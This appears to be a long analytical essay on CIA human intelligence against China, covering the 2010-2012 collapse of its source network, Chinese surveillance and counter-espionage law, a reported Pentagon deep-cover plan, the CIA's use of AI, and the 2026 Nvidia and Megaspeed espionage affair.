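The CIA also advertises for Chinese volunteers. In May 2025 it released two Mandarin videos on social media, with instructions for contacting the agency anonymously. Stars and Stripes reported that one is about the wealth gap between ordinary Chinese people and the party elite, and the other is about senior officials who suddenly disappear. In February 2026 the CIA released another video, which CBS News described as an attempt to recruit military officers. It appeared a few weeks after Beijing announced that it was investigating Zhang Youxia, China's most senior general.

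The CIA's public appeals have addressed only the grievances of officials and soldiers, even though Ellis was already talking about Chinese technology before the February video. An engineer could follow the instructions in these videos, but none of them is about companies. Perhaps the agency thinks a video about purges is more effective than one about unpaid overtime, or prefers to approach engineers quietly.

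CIA officials say they have evidence that people in China are watching the videos despite censorship. They also say that similar videos the agency released for Russians in 2023 led people in Russia to make contact, but they gave the Post no details. Ratcliffe said in February 2026 that the Mandarin campaign had reached many Chinese citizens.

Outsiders can confirm little of this. They can see how many views the videos get, but not how many viewers become sources. China also blocks YouTube and X, so most viewers there need software that makes them appear to be somewhere else. The decision to make another video suggests that the CIA was satisfied with the earlier ones, though an agency might also continue because the videos are cheap and annoy Beijing. Global Times says that the CIA's appeals to Chinese speakers have become a subject of online ridicule. This is probably true, but it hardly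 matters, because a few good sources would make the videos worthwhile for the CIA.

Sorting the replies is harder than attracting them. Suppose 2,000 people get in touch, and all but 40 clearly have nothing to offer. Of the 40, perhaps ten are genuine and the ministry has sent the other 30 to learn how the CIA works. The CIA has to communicate with all 40 to find out which are genuine, without giving the 30 anything that would help them catch the ten. The CIA failed at almost the same task around 2010.

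### The network China destroyed

In 2010 the CIA had its best information in years about the inner workings of the Chinese government. By the end of the year that information was dwindling, and by early 2011 senior officers realized their sources were disappearing, according to Protothema's *Killing C.I.A. informants, China crippled U.S. spying operations* (2017), a reprint of a New York Times story based on interviews with ten current and former US officials. The Washington Times (2023) adds that some sources began sending questionable information. Chinese officers may already have been controlling those sources.

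The CIA and the FBI opened a joint investigation, reportedly code-named Honey Badger, in a secret office in northern Virginia. They reviewed every operation in Beijing and investigated nearly everyone in the US embassy, however senior. Meanwhile, more sources vanished. Three officials told the Times that the Chinese shot one source in front of his colleagues in the courtyard of a government building.

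The CIA tried to save its remaining sources. Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* reports that several got out of China, and that the last CIA officer to meet sources there handed out large sums of cash to help others flee. By 2013 the FBI and CIA had concluded that China was no longer as successful at identifying CIA sources, though it is not clear why.

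The published counts of the victims differ a good deal:

| Account | Killed | Total killed, jailed or detained |
|---|---|---|
| Protothema | At least 12 | 18 to 20 |
| Foreign Policy | About 30, including people close to the sources | Not given |
| The Washington Times | At least 1 | Up to 30 |
| Stars and Stripes | Not given separately | Up to 24 |

The accounts also disagree about what happened after the arrests. Foreign Policy's informants said China eventually killed every source it detained, while The Washington Times reports that most went to prison. Both could be partly right if China executed some prisoners after the first officials had made their count. Foreign Policy's figure also includes people "in their orbit", which might mean relatives or colleagues who were never CIA sources.

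Some reports repeat earlier death counts without adding evidence. Citizen Lab's *Statement on the fatal flaws found in a defunct CIA covert communications* (2022) gives "more than two dozen" deaths, but it takes the number from a Yahoo News investigation, *The CIA's communications suffered a catastrophic compromise. It started in Iran* (Dorfman and McLaughlin, 2018). Dorfman also wrote the Foreign Policy article. China has published no list, and the American figures all come from officials who spoke anonymously. It seems safe to say that China caught about 20 to 30 people and killed at least a dozen.

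#### Jerry Chun Shing Lee

Lee was a CIA case officer from 1994 to 2007 and later lived in Hong Kong. In April 2010, two Chinese intelligence officers approached him with a gift of $100,000 in cash and promised to take care of him "for life" if he cooperated, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Espionage*. They began sending him requests for information in May. That month he paid about $17,000 in cash into his bank account, the first of many such deposits, and wrote a document describing a sensitive CIA operation and where the agency would send certain officers.

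In August 2012 the FBI searched Lee's hotel room in Honolulu. Agents found a thumb drive that had held the document, and notebooks with the true names of sources, meeting places and phone numbers. Lee admitted he had written the document in response to Chinese requests, but said he never handed it over. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2019, and a judge sentenced him to 19 years in prison.

The timing fits, because the losses began within months of the Chinese approach. The money is suspicious too. Prosecutors said Lee deposited more than $840,000 over three years while his tobacco business was failing. Kevin Mallory, another former CIA officer, sold secrets to China for only $25,000.

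But the prosecutors acknowledged that they had no direct evidence of what Lee gave the Chinese, or even that the cash came from China, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Ex-CIA officer and former Hawaii resident gets 19 years*. They said his notes named eight sources, whom he had recruited and handled himself. His lawyer replied that there was no evidence any of the eight had been harmed, and that the government would know if they had been. A prosecutor answered that whether actual harm occurred was "in some ways irrelevant". That is a reasonable argument about Lee's sentence, but it doesn't help explain the deaths.

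Even if China caught all eight people named in Lee's notes, another 10 to 22 losses would remain unexplained, depending on the count. Lee may have remembered more than he wrote down, but he had left the CIA three years before the losses began, and his notes mostly concerned work before 2004. The Washington Times says he had access to sources' identities. Foreign Policy's informants said he wouldn't have known who the lost sources were, because the CIA restricts such information tightly. An officer knows the sources he has handled, so the two statements conflict only if Lee also knew other officers' sources.

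#### The communication system

The CIA used a temporary internet-based system to exchange messages with new sources and a separate one for sources it had come to trust. This was meant to protect the trusted sources. If a new recruit turned out to be working for China, he could expose only the temporary system, which the CIA would then abandon.

An error connected the temporary system to the main one. After the losses began, the FBI and the National Security Agency tested the temporary system and found that an expert who got into it could also reach the main one, Foreign Policy reports. There were also digital links to the US government, some of them to the CIA's own website, which would have revealed the system's owner to a Chinese investigator who found them.

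The systems may have been connected for only a few months, but in that time the Chinese broke in, using a special team they had set up from the Ministry of State Security and the military's eavesdropping service. It remains unclear how they first got hold of the temporary system. They may have sent the CIA a false volunteer, seized a real source's computer, or noticed unusual internet traffic.

The CIA had first used the system in Middle Eastern war zones, where few opponents monitored the internet closely. A former official described the attitude of those working on China as "invincible". Iran found the flaw first and probably told Beijing, according to a later Foreign Policy article. In 2013, according to Dorfman and McLaughlin, hundreds of CIA officers worked to take down or rebuild communication websites around the world and get sources to safety.

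Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later showed how poorly the CIA's websites were disguised. Starting from just one, its researchers used publicly available tools to find 885 related sites. The sites were defunct by then, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. Still, lives had depended on the sites staying hidden, and the Chinese team had far greater resources than Citizen Lab.

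#### Carelessness and other leaks

Some investigators blamed the way CIA officers in Beijing worked. FBI agents became convinced that officers traveled too often by the same routes to the same meeting places. Former officials told the Times that some officers met sources at a restaurant where Chinese intelligence had hidden microphones and employed the waiters. Other former officials told the Post that the CIA had recruited large numbers of Chinese officials too hastily in the early 2000s.

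China may also have had help that investigators never identified. Around the same time, Chinese spies compromised National Security Agency surveillance in Taiwan by infiltrating Taiwanese intelligence, and the CIA discovered Chinese operatives among its job applicants. These events made it more believable that there was a traitor, though they don't explain how China found particular sources.

#### Why the investigators disagreed

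Mark Kelton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, at first resisted the theory that there was a traitor. In the 1990s the FBI had wrongly suspected his friend Brian Kelley, a CIA officer, of spying for Russia, while the real spy was an FBI agent, Robert Hanssen. Kelton often brought up the case in meetings and said he wouldn't accuse anyone without ironclad evidence. Some of the people who had built the Chinese network rejected the criticism of their methods and thought they were caught in a turf war inside the CIA.

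They all had something to protect. If the cause was Lee, the CIA had failed to notice a disloyal officer. If it was the communication system, its designers were to blame, and if it was the meetings, the officers in Beijing were to blame. A former official told Foreign Policy that the joint task force eventually concluded that a "confluence and combination of events" was responsible.

The ministry probably found the sources in more than one way. The flawed system best explains why it moved so quickly and always arrested the right people, but some of the sources it identified weren't actively using the system. Lee or a careless meeting could have led the ministry to one source, whose computer gave it access to the system, and surveillance of other sources' meetings could have exposed the rest.

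After the losses, CIA officers in China went back to older methods, including secret in-person meetings. Some former officials believe no internet-based system can protect a source for life, because someone may eventually break its encryption. But in-person meetings have become more dangerous too.

### What makes China harder now

Beijing alone is believed to have more than a million surveillance cameras, often with facial recognition software, according to Stars and Stripes. Glenn Chafetz, who was the CIA's first chief of tradecraft and operational technology, told the Post that investigators could find a meeting days or months later by searching stored video with AI, so an officer has to be "perfect forever".

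Some arithmetic shows how powerful such a search can be. Suppose the ministry learns that a CIA officer went to three secret meetings in Beijing, a city of about 22 million people, and that one resident in a thousand was near the meeting place each time. The cameras and phone records would produce 22,000 candidates for the first meeting. By chance, only about 22 of them would also have been near the second. The expected number near all three is 0.022, so the ministry would have good reason to suspect anyone who was.

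In practice the search would produce more innocent matches, because people's movements follow patterns. If all three meetings took place near the same subway station, thousands of commuters would match. The ministry also has to know who the CIA officer is and where the officer went. The AI tools are more useful for searching old recordings after a single discovery than for watching everybody at once.

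During the pandemic, Chinese spies complained to contractors that their camera surveillance of foreign diplomats and intelligence officers in Beijing's embassy district was inadequate, according to memos that the New York Times obtained. They wanted an AI program that would produce instant profiles from license plates, phone data and contacts, The Japan Times reports. The memos don't show whether they got it, but AI has improved so much since then that they probably have most of what they wanted.

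To find CIA officers, China has used files on 21.5 million people that its hackers stole from the Office of Personnel Management. Around 2013, US officials noticed that Chinese operatives were identifying undercover CIA staff in Africa and Europe, sometimes as soon as they had passed passport control. They concluded that China was probably combining stolen records with travel data. According to Foreign Policy, Chinese intelligence had built databases of flights and passengers by about 2010 and hacked biometric data from Bangkok's airport.

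The stolen files are less useful against many of the officers who joined the CIA in 2026. A recruit aged 25 was about 14 when the United States disclosed the theft in 2015, and had no security clearance file to steal. The files may well include older recruits from the military or defense companies, as well as the experienced officers who train and supervise the new ones. Chinese intelligence could look for young Americans who repeatedly appear near those experienced officers.

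The law has also become stricter. The revised counter-espionage law, in force since July 2023, extends espionage from state secrets to other documents, data and materials that bear on "national security and interests", a phrase it does not define. Data on a chip factory's yield could easily qualify. The law also treats seeking to work for a foreign spy organization as espionage, so an engineer might break it by answering a CIA video, before giving away any secrets. Investigators can inspect phones and computers and stop people from leaving the country, and citizens must report spying. Espionage can carry the death penalty in the worst cases under China's criminal law.

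A few weeks before the new law took effect, state security officers raided Capvision, a consultancy that arranged paid conversations between its clients and industry experts. Such conversations are a normal part of market research, but they also look a lot like the early stages of recruitment, and a CIA officer could use them as cover. Engineers who once talked freely to foreign consultants now have reason to refuse, which protects secrets but also deprives Chinese companies of legitimate foreign business.

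The ministry can enforce the law far from Beijing. Testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2016 describes provincial departments and municipal and county bureaus under the central ministry. A factory in a provincial city therefore has state security officers nearby who can get to know its managers and warn its staff.

Chinese and Russian spies also "keep getting caught", a retired CIA officer told the Post. Susan Miller, the retired station chief, said the agency had become choosier and that she would rather have one good source than 20 mediocre ones. Her view is humane, since a mediocre source can go to prison for supplying something trivial. It also suggests that the number of new operations officers matters less than how well they choose sources.

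### "Fatal blow" and "greatly improved"

The Ministry of State Security says that the CIA's networks in China have suffered a "fatal blow" in recent years, according to Global Times. In July 2023 William Burns said that the CIA had "made progress" in rebuilding. The Washington Times called this the CIA's first public acknowledgment of the losses. In May 2025 an unnamed senior US intelligence official told the Post that human intelligence collection on China "has greatly improved".

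These claims contradict each other less than they seem to. What happened from 2010 to 2012 can fairly be called a fatal blow, and almost any recovery after it would be a great improvement. If the CIA had three good sources in 2013 and has nine now, for example, collection has improved greatly but the network is still small. Collection in China could also have improved despite the fall in the CIA's recruitment of new sources worldwide since 2019, either because the agency moved its best officers to China or because a few recruits there turned out to be unusually valuable.

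Global Times gives no dates, names or numbers for the ministry's claim. If the ministry means the old network, the claim is true but is weak evidence about the CIA today. If it means a newer one, there should be evidence, such as trials, but the ministry might keep these secret to feed the CIA false information through captured sources. US officials have even more reason to be vague, because a convincing example could get someone killed. They also want money from Congress and would like Chinese leaders to distrust their own staff.

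The American claim is slightly more believable, because the CIA has spent much more on China since 2021 and started from so little. But neither claim is about companies, and even a greatly improved network might consist entirely of officials and soldiers.

### Whether the November 2026 breach exposed CIA staff

Hackers broke into one of the CIA's unclassified systems in 2026, but no published evidence shows that they exposed CIA staff. The system analyzes public and commercial information, such as social media posts and satellite images. The breach also affected the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), which reprints a New York Times story of 24 November.

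A source told Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, that the exposure was limited and involved no classified networks. *An Unclassified CIA System Was Breached in a Cyberattack, AP Source Says* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it was unclear who the hackers were or what information they had compromised, so they might have obtained the names on user accounts. Most of the accounts would belong to analysts, many of whom work openly for the CIA, but an operations officer might have had one too.

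The analysts' searches may be more useful to China than their names. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that seeing what analysts search for would reveal US priorities and blind spots. For example, if the analysts had looked up every packaging engineer at one Chinese chipmaker, the ministry would know whom to watch.

Investigators had not established who was responsible. Two people familiar with the matter told the Times that early signs pointed to China, including the use of Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released earlier in the year. The use of Artex is weak evidence by itself, because the tool has been available to anyone since July and researchers have linked it to attacks on businesses worldwide. The CIA's own February 2025 email about its new employees remains a better-documented danger to young officers than this breach.

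### The Pentagon's plan for officers posing as executives

Officers posing as businesspeople could meet Chinese engineers without the disadvantage of an embassy job. In October 2026 The Washington Post reported, citing six people familiar with the matter, that the Pentagon was planning a program that would use such officers, as a covert part of its economic warfare against China and other competitors. Tom Rakusan, a former head of CIA operations who now advises the deputy defense secretary, is overseeing it, according to IANS's *Pentagon plans deep-cover spy programme to wage economic warfare on China* (2026), a summary of the Post's report. Congressional committees did not appear to have been briefed on the program.

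The Pentagon's deputy press secretary called the information "simply not true" and said the Post's informants were either badly misinformed or deliberately misleading it. The six informants could be wrong about the program's purpose or its chances of approval, particularly in a department where officials discuss many ideas that come to nothing, but they are less likely to have invented the whole program. A former senior CIA official accused Rakusan of trying to build his own CIA inside the Defense Department.

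Xinhua's *Pentagon eyes deep-cover spy network targeting rivals* (2026) points out that officers under such cover can't work from US government buildings. The cover is also hard to maintain. Former officials told the Post that military service records are difficult to hide, and that biometrics and other "digital dust" make false identities risky. A supposed chip investor needs former colleagues, old photographs and a career that a suspicious engineer can look up online. A real executive who secretly works for the government has all of these, but the Post's sources described operatives going undercover rather than executives working as spies.

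In April 2012 the Pentagon announced the Defense Clandestine Service, which was to extend military espionage beyond war zones to targets such as China and Iran (UPI, 2012). The Pentagon had reportedly asked Congress to let its spies pose as businessmen abroad, according to Dawn. The plan called for as many as 1,000 undercover officers overseas.

In December 2012 the Senate voted to stop the Pentagon from employing more spies than it had that April. The Senate Armed Services Committee complained that the department wasted expensively trained officers, managed their careers badly, sent them to unproductive places and had trouble with their cover, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Puts Brakes on Defense Clandestine Service*. By 2014 the Pentagon had cut its plan to a maximum of 500 officers and told most of them to concentrate on military needs, the South China Morning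 Post's *Pentagon scales down its plans for new spy agency* reported.

The 2026 plan faces most of the same problems, and cover is harder to maintain than it was in 2012. It might still work on a small scale. Twenty officers with real business experience could meet more Chinese chip engineers than hundreds of former soldiers with invented careers. But they could also approach the same engineer as the CIA, and two groups of Americans asking about the same factory would be easier to notice than one.

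## What human sources add to hacking and open material, and who uses the reports

Human sources are the slowest and most dangerous way to learn about a Chinese technology company. They are worth the danger mainly for things that nobody published or wrote down, such as why a company delayed a model or what an official told its founder over dinner. The CIA can answer most other questions faster by hacking or reading public material.

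### Three ways to learn about a company

The speeds in this table are rough estimates, since the CIA publishes none.

| Method | Reveals best | Speed | How it misleads | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human sources | Plans, motives, unwritten decisions | Months or years to recruit, then weeks or months between reports | Sources exaggerate, repeat gossip or secretly work for China | The source goes to prison or dies |
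| Hacking and interception | Files, messages, computer logs | Weeks or months to get in, then hours | Files may be old, planted or hard to understand | China finds the break-in and closes it |
| Open material | Released models, papers, company filings, trade flows, buildings | Minutes to months | Companies publish what suits them | Very low |

Suppose the US government wants to know how many chips a Chinese AI developer is using to train its next model. Satellite images show a data center with enough power and cooling equipment for 50 megawatts. An AI chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so the data center could run about 36,000 chips, or 25,000 of a newer type that needs 2 kilowatts. An analyst can make this estimate in a day without endangering anybody, but the images don't show whether the building is full or what the chips are doing.

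Hackers who got into the software that schedules the developer's computing jobs might find that the developer has exactly 30,000 chips and uses 22,000 of them for one project. No employee would remember the figures so precisely. But the software's log might identify the project only by a number, and it would leave out another 10,000 chips that the developer rents in Malaysia under a different company's name.

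An engineer on the project might know about Malaysia, and might also know that the founder wants to hold back the finished model until after a summit with the United States. His figures would be rounded and could be four months old by the time he next traveled abroad and met a CIA officer.

Each method's reliability depends on the question. A downloaded model is nearly perfect evidence of what that model can do, and no human source could improve on it. Customs data can show how many chipmaking machines China imported in March, but not how many work. A company's public statements about its plans are much weaker evidence than a private conversation with someone who attended the planning meeting, though even an honest attendee may be wrong.

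The CIA should therefore save its human sources for questions that the other methods can't answer. AI is changing which questions those are. If it speeds up hacking as much as Ellis says, the CIA should need fewer engineers to copy files. But Chinese companies can also use AI to defend their networks, or they can disconnect the most important ones from the internet. The CIA would then need people to get in again.

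### How the methods combine

The CIA's hackers sometimes have to recruit a source or send an officer somewhere dangerous to gain access to a computer, according to The Record. A chip factory, for example, may keep its production machines on a network with no outside connection. An engineer there could plug in a small device, or tell the hackers which software the machines run and when a contractor comes to update it.

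The best-known operation of this kind was probably Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant in the late 2000s. Dutch journalists have reported that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence helped get it into the plant. Stuxnet was used for sabotage, but a recruited insider can also install a program that steals test data.

Once the hackers are in, the source may be able to stop copying files and meet the CIA less often, which makes him safer. But a device is physical evidence, and if the factory's security staff find it, he will be one of the few people who had access to the room.

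The CIA can also use intercepted data to test a human source. Suppose it thinks a new source in a chip company is equally likely to be genuine or controlled by China's Ministry of State Security. It checks three of his claims against intercepted email and finds that all three are true. Suppose a genuine source would get each such claim right 90% of the time, and a controlled one 60%, because the ministry mixes harmless facts with false information. The odds that he is genuine are now (0.9 ÷ 0.6)³, or about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%.

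One true claim that the ministry badly wants to keep secret is better evidence than all three. If a controlled source would supply it only 20% of the time, the odds that the source is genuine become 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%. The CIA learns little about a source by asking for easily checked facts if the ministry would willingly reveal them.

The evidence also has to be independent. If the source says the factory's yield is 60% and an intercepted email gives the same figure, both may come from one slide that a manager invented for a ministry inspection. American analysts made a similar and serious mistake before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they relied on an Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who had told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories. Other sources seemed to support him, but he later admitted that he had made up the story.

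Disagreement between sources can be more useful than agreement. If the log lists 30,000 chips and the engineer insists there are 40,000, an analyst who asks why may discover that the other 10,000 are in Malaysia.

### The Center for Cyber Intelligence

The Center for Cyber Intelligence, which a former CIA official called a "huge outfit with a huge budget", does most of the CIA's hacking. It was part of the Directorate of Digital Innovation from 2015 until October 2025, when Ratcliffe made it a mission center. According to The Record, its leaders now report directly to him, and it has priority access to money and staff.

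Ratcliffe then turned the old directorate into a Directorate of Mission Systems, which protects the CIA's own computers and data and no longer does any offensive hacking or open-source work. In the speech text the CIA published in July 2026, he called the center a "sword" and the new directorate a "shield".

The CIA also broke up the Transnational and Technology Mission Center, which Burns had created in 2021, and gave its functions to other offices doing similar work. This may have been sensible, although the agency's director ranks new technology alongside China as the top priority. A chip specialist is probably more useful sitting next to the officers who run Chinese sources than in a separate center that also handles climate change and global health.

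Ellis said in April that the promotion was "paying dividends" because the CIA could deploy new tools and reach more priority targets, Defense One reports. Outsiders can't check this. They know about the center's tools mainly from a huge collection of its files that WikiLeaks published in 2017, which included ways to break into iPhones and Windows computers and to turn Samsung televisions into listening devices. Joshua Schulte, a software engineer at the center, had stolen the files, and he received a 40-year sentence for this and other crimes.

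Hacking doesn't put a source's life at risk the way a secret meeting does, but one leak can ruin many operations at once. After WikiLeaks published the files, every company and government the CIA targeted could search its own machines for the same tools.

The center may also have to choose between spying and attacking. Ratcliffe told senators at his confirmation hearing that adversaries who attack the United States online should face consequences. But if the center shut down a Chinese hacking group's servers, it would lose whatever it had been reading on them. One former official told The Record that the Pentagon, rather than the CIA, would carry out cyberattacks meant as a deterrent. That would let the center concentrate on spying, provided the Pentagon checked with the CIA before destroying computers the agency was using to collect intelligence.

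### How the CIA uses AI on what it collects

Ellis said in his April speech that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He did not say what the report was about or how much of it analysts rewrote. The number of projects is also hard to interpret, since a translation program and a system for planning operations would each count as one.

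The next step is the AI "coworkers" that Ellis promised. According to Defense One, they will be built into the software that analysts already use, and will flag trends, help draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's standards for good analysis. Ellis expects the CIA to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" within ten years.

AI will probably help most at first by sorting files. Suppose hackers copy 200,000 files from a Chinese chip company, of which 100 matter. Ten analysts who each read 50 files a day would need 400 working days to read them all. An AI filter that catches 95% of the important files and wrongly picks 1% of the others would leave about 2,100 files, which the same analysts could read in a little over four days.

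If the company calls its unreleased chip "the spring catalog", the filter would miss five important files, possibly the most secret ones. An engineer there could supply that name in one sentence. The analysts could then rerun the search, so AI makes some of a source's small remarks much more valuable.

AI also makes sources harder to protect. It finds more connections if it can read everything, and Ratcliffe wants to standardize data across the CIA to make such searches easier. But the CIA protects its sources by letting very few people read about each one. If an AI system had read every source's reports, a disloyal officer could ask it who supplied the yield figures. The agency can limit what the system shows each user, but then an analyst may never learn that two sources contradict each other.

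Choosing a supplier is also difficult. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to ease restrictions on using its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated its products a supply chain risk, and Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out, which Anthropic challenged in court, Defense One reports. Without naming the company, Ellis said the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI. Using several suppliers would reduce its dependence on any one company, but would not help much if the best model for reading Chinese engineering documents came from a company the government had banned.

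Ellis said of the planned AI assistants, "It won't do the thinking for our analysts." That may describe what the CIA intends more than what AI can do, because drafting a key judgment already takes a lot of thinking. Meeting sources, persuading them and deciding how much danger to put them in will probably remain human work the longest, and somebody also has to answer for mistakes. Ratcliffe said that "only people can decide which path to follow", but he also predicted that more officers would need to be as comfortable with computer code as with handling sources.

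### Who reads the reports

Suppose an engineer tells a CIA officer that his factory's yield has risen to 60%. The officer writes a report, and a colleague removes anything that could identify the engineer, describing him as something like "a source with direct access". Analysts compare the figure with equipment imports and satellite images, then write an assessment for officials unfamiliar with the factory.

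Each step removes detail, which protects the source but makes the report harder to judge. An official may not know whether the source saw the test data himself or heard about it from someone else. Words for probability can also get lost. In American intelligence assessments, "likely" normally means a chance of 55% to 80%. If an aide shortens "the yield has likely doubled" to "the yield has doubled", the president may take as fact something the analysts gave about a two-in-three chance of being true.

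The White House would want the yield figure for a decision about trade with China, and might give it one line in the president's daily briefing. Officials at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, would want much more detail, including the factory's legal name and the machines it uses.

The Commerce Department can put a foreign company on the Entity List, which means the company needs a license to buy American technology. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, makes the decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), and the CIA has no vote on it.

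Intelligence is easier to use for blacklisting a company, such as a chip reseller, than for prosecuting its owner. The committee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a company poses a significant risk, and it can keep the details secret. Prosecutors have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt and generally have to show the defense their evidence, which could expose a source.

Congress can use intelligence to write laws, approve budgets and question officials. The most sensitive matters may go only to the "Gang of Eight", which is made up of the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. These eight can press the president privately, but they can't tell voters or most of their colleagues what they know.

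US agencies may also warn a company that foreign spies are after it, but they are not supposed to give it a competitor's secrets. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against spies, while some executives find the help one-sided. Both may be right, because an investigator trying to protect a chip designer might ask for its visitor logs but be unable to explain why, so the company would learn nothing in return.

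The CIA has doubled its technology reporting, but export-control officials and its other readers have limited time to read it.

### Nvidia and Megaspeed

In the autumn of 2026, the press revealed that US intelligence had warned the president months earlier about Chinese spying on an American company. The warnings apparently changed very little. They went to the same people who would read reports from a source in a Chinese chip factory.

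Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Alice Huang used to run, became Nvidia's biggest customer in Southeast Asia. She is a Chinese citizen and had a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, though they are not from the same family.

Some of this was already public. In May 2025 a Taiwanese news channel broadcast footage of the two talking in a Taipei restaurant, as Tatlow (2026) notes in *What Kind of 'Asset' Was Alice Huang—and What Did China Want?*. That October, The New York Times reported that the US government was scrutinizing Megaspeed's orders. According to Feng (2026) in *China is outshining the US at the spy game*, the New York hedge fund Culper Research said in May 2026 that it had documents showing that the Chinese company Alibaba was secretly financing Megaspeed. Culper was betting that Nvidia's share price would fall, so it had a motive to make the documents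 sound alarming.

The public couldn't see Alice Huang's reported contacts with Chinese intelligence. According to ChinaTechNews' *'Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot'* (2026), which relays the first New York Times story, US agencies had her under surveillance, discovered the relationship and concluded that she was sending information to Beijing. Feng words the assessment more cautiously, saying that the Ministry of State Security had "likely" recruited her to target Jensen Huang, collect information about American chips and influence export policy.

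The published accounts credit surveillance and a smuggling investigation. They don't mention a human source, though officials would certainly leave one out. A source in the ministry could have helped establish whether she took orders from its officers or just answered when they called, which surveillance often can't settle.

#### Who knew, and what they did

Secretary of State Marco Rubio oversaw the writing of a highly classified memo on the relationship. *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the memo went to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, among others, before Trump's visit to China from 13 to 15 May. Rubio also warned Trump in person aboard Air Force One, before the plane stopped in Anchorage and Jensen Huang joined the delegation. Trump said in November that he might have seen the memo but didn't recall it, and that "certainly, it didn't make much of an impact on me."

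Rubio's memo presented a CIA report in stronger terms than the CIA itself had used, according to a report relayed in Hindustan Times' *Marco Rubio's memo presented CIA report on Jensen Huang in stronger terms* (2026). If so, Trump could have had a good reason to discount the memo, though he hasn't given that as his reason.

On 14 May, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200 chips, an advanced Nvidia model. Nvidia had disclosed one H200 export license in February, and evidence about its chief executive's private life doesn't settle whether China should have the chips, so the approvals don't necessarily mean that Lutnick ignored the warning. But the evidence does suggest that officials should have been more careful about taking the chief executive's advice on the subject.

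The Justice Department took over the Megaspeed case from Commerce and opened a criminal investigation into whether the company had diverted restricted chips to China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). But Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List on 10 November.

The New York Times had already published the story on 29 October, and on 8 November Jensen Huang admitted to an affair. He resigned within a week. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump intervened, and that Trump said his administration had assured the company there were no national security concerns. Trump also said, citing the attorney general, that the government knew of nothing illegal Huang had done, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*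 (Orton, 2026).

ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department moved hours later to blacklist Megaspeed and six other companies. The department cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips, but did not state that any of them had done so.

The Times later reported that the government had revoked Jensen Huang's security clearance days after he first lost his job, according to Republic World's *CIA Chief Flags China's Intelligence Links In Nvidia Chip Controversy* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the assurance that his return raised no security concerns. The government may have thought he could run Nvidia safely without access to secrets, but most of the chip designs China wants belong to Nvidia and aren't classified.

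#### What is established

| Claim | Evidence for it | Denial or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang had an affair with Alice Huang | He has admitted it | None |
| She gave information to the Ministry of State Security | US intelligence findings that officials described to reporters | China calls the allegation a smear |
| Nvidia's secrets leaked | Officials' suspicions | He denies giving her any, and Nvidia's board has "no reason to believe" any leaked |
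| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | A criminal investigation and the Commerce Department's finding of risk | Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
| Rubio warned Trump in May | Press reports citing officials | Trump plays down the warning but has not clearly denied it |

Only the first claim is beyond dispute. The second is probably true, because several US agencies appear to have accepted it even though it was awkward for the president they serve. Alice Huang's whereabouts are unknown, and she has given no public account. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, called the allegation "unsubstantiated", but he would have said this even if it were true.

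Ratcliffe first discussed the case in public on 5 December, at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. The New York Times reported that he "broadly confirmed" Alice Huang's ties to Chinese intelligence. But when an interviewer asked him directly about them, he replied that any Chinese national must share information with the country's intelligence services, according to Republic World. That claim covers every Chinese national, so it is poor evidence about Huang in particular. He cited military-civil fusion, which is a policy, but the legal duty comes mainly from China's National Intelligence Law of 2017.

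His other remarks are better evidence. He mentioned efforts by several US agencies to track her contacts, which they would be unlikely to do for an ordinary businesswoman. He had also discussed her with the Gang of Eight, and Geraghty (2026) argues in *Enough With the Implausible 'Alice Huang Might Not Be a Spy' Spin* that he would have had little reason to do so if she had never endangered national security. This argument is weaker if they spoke after 29 October, when congressional leaders would have asked him about her even if the intelligence was weak.

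### Intelligence that officials don't act on

Rubio's memo was circulating at least 194 days before the Commerce Department moved against Megaspeed, while the New York Times story appeared only 25 days before. The government seems to have responded much faster to publicity than to the secretary of state's classified warning.

Some of the delay may have been deliberate. If the government had blacklisted Megaspeed in May, the company's staff would have learned that they were under suspicion and could have destroyed records that prosecutors needed. Agencies watching Alice Huang may have wanted to see whom else she met. Trump also reportedly worried about disrupting Nvidia's sales, which were helping the economy and the stock market, and about further complicating trade relations with China.

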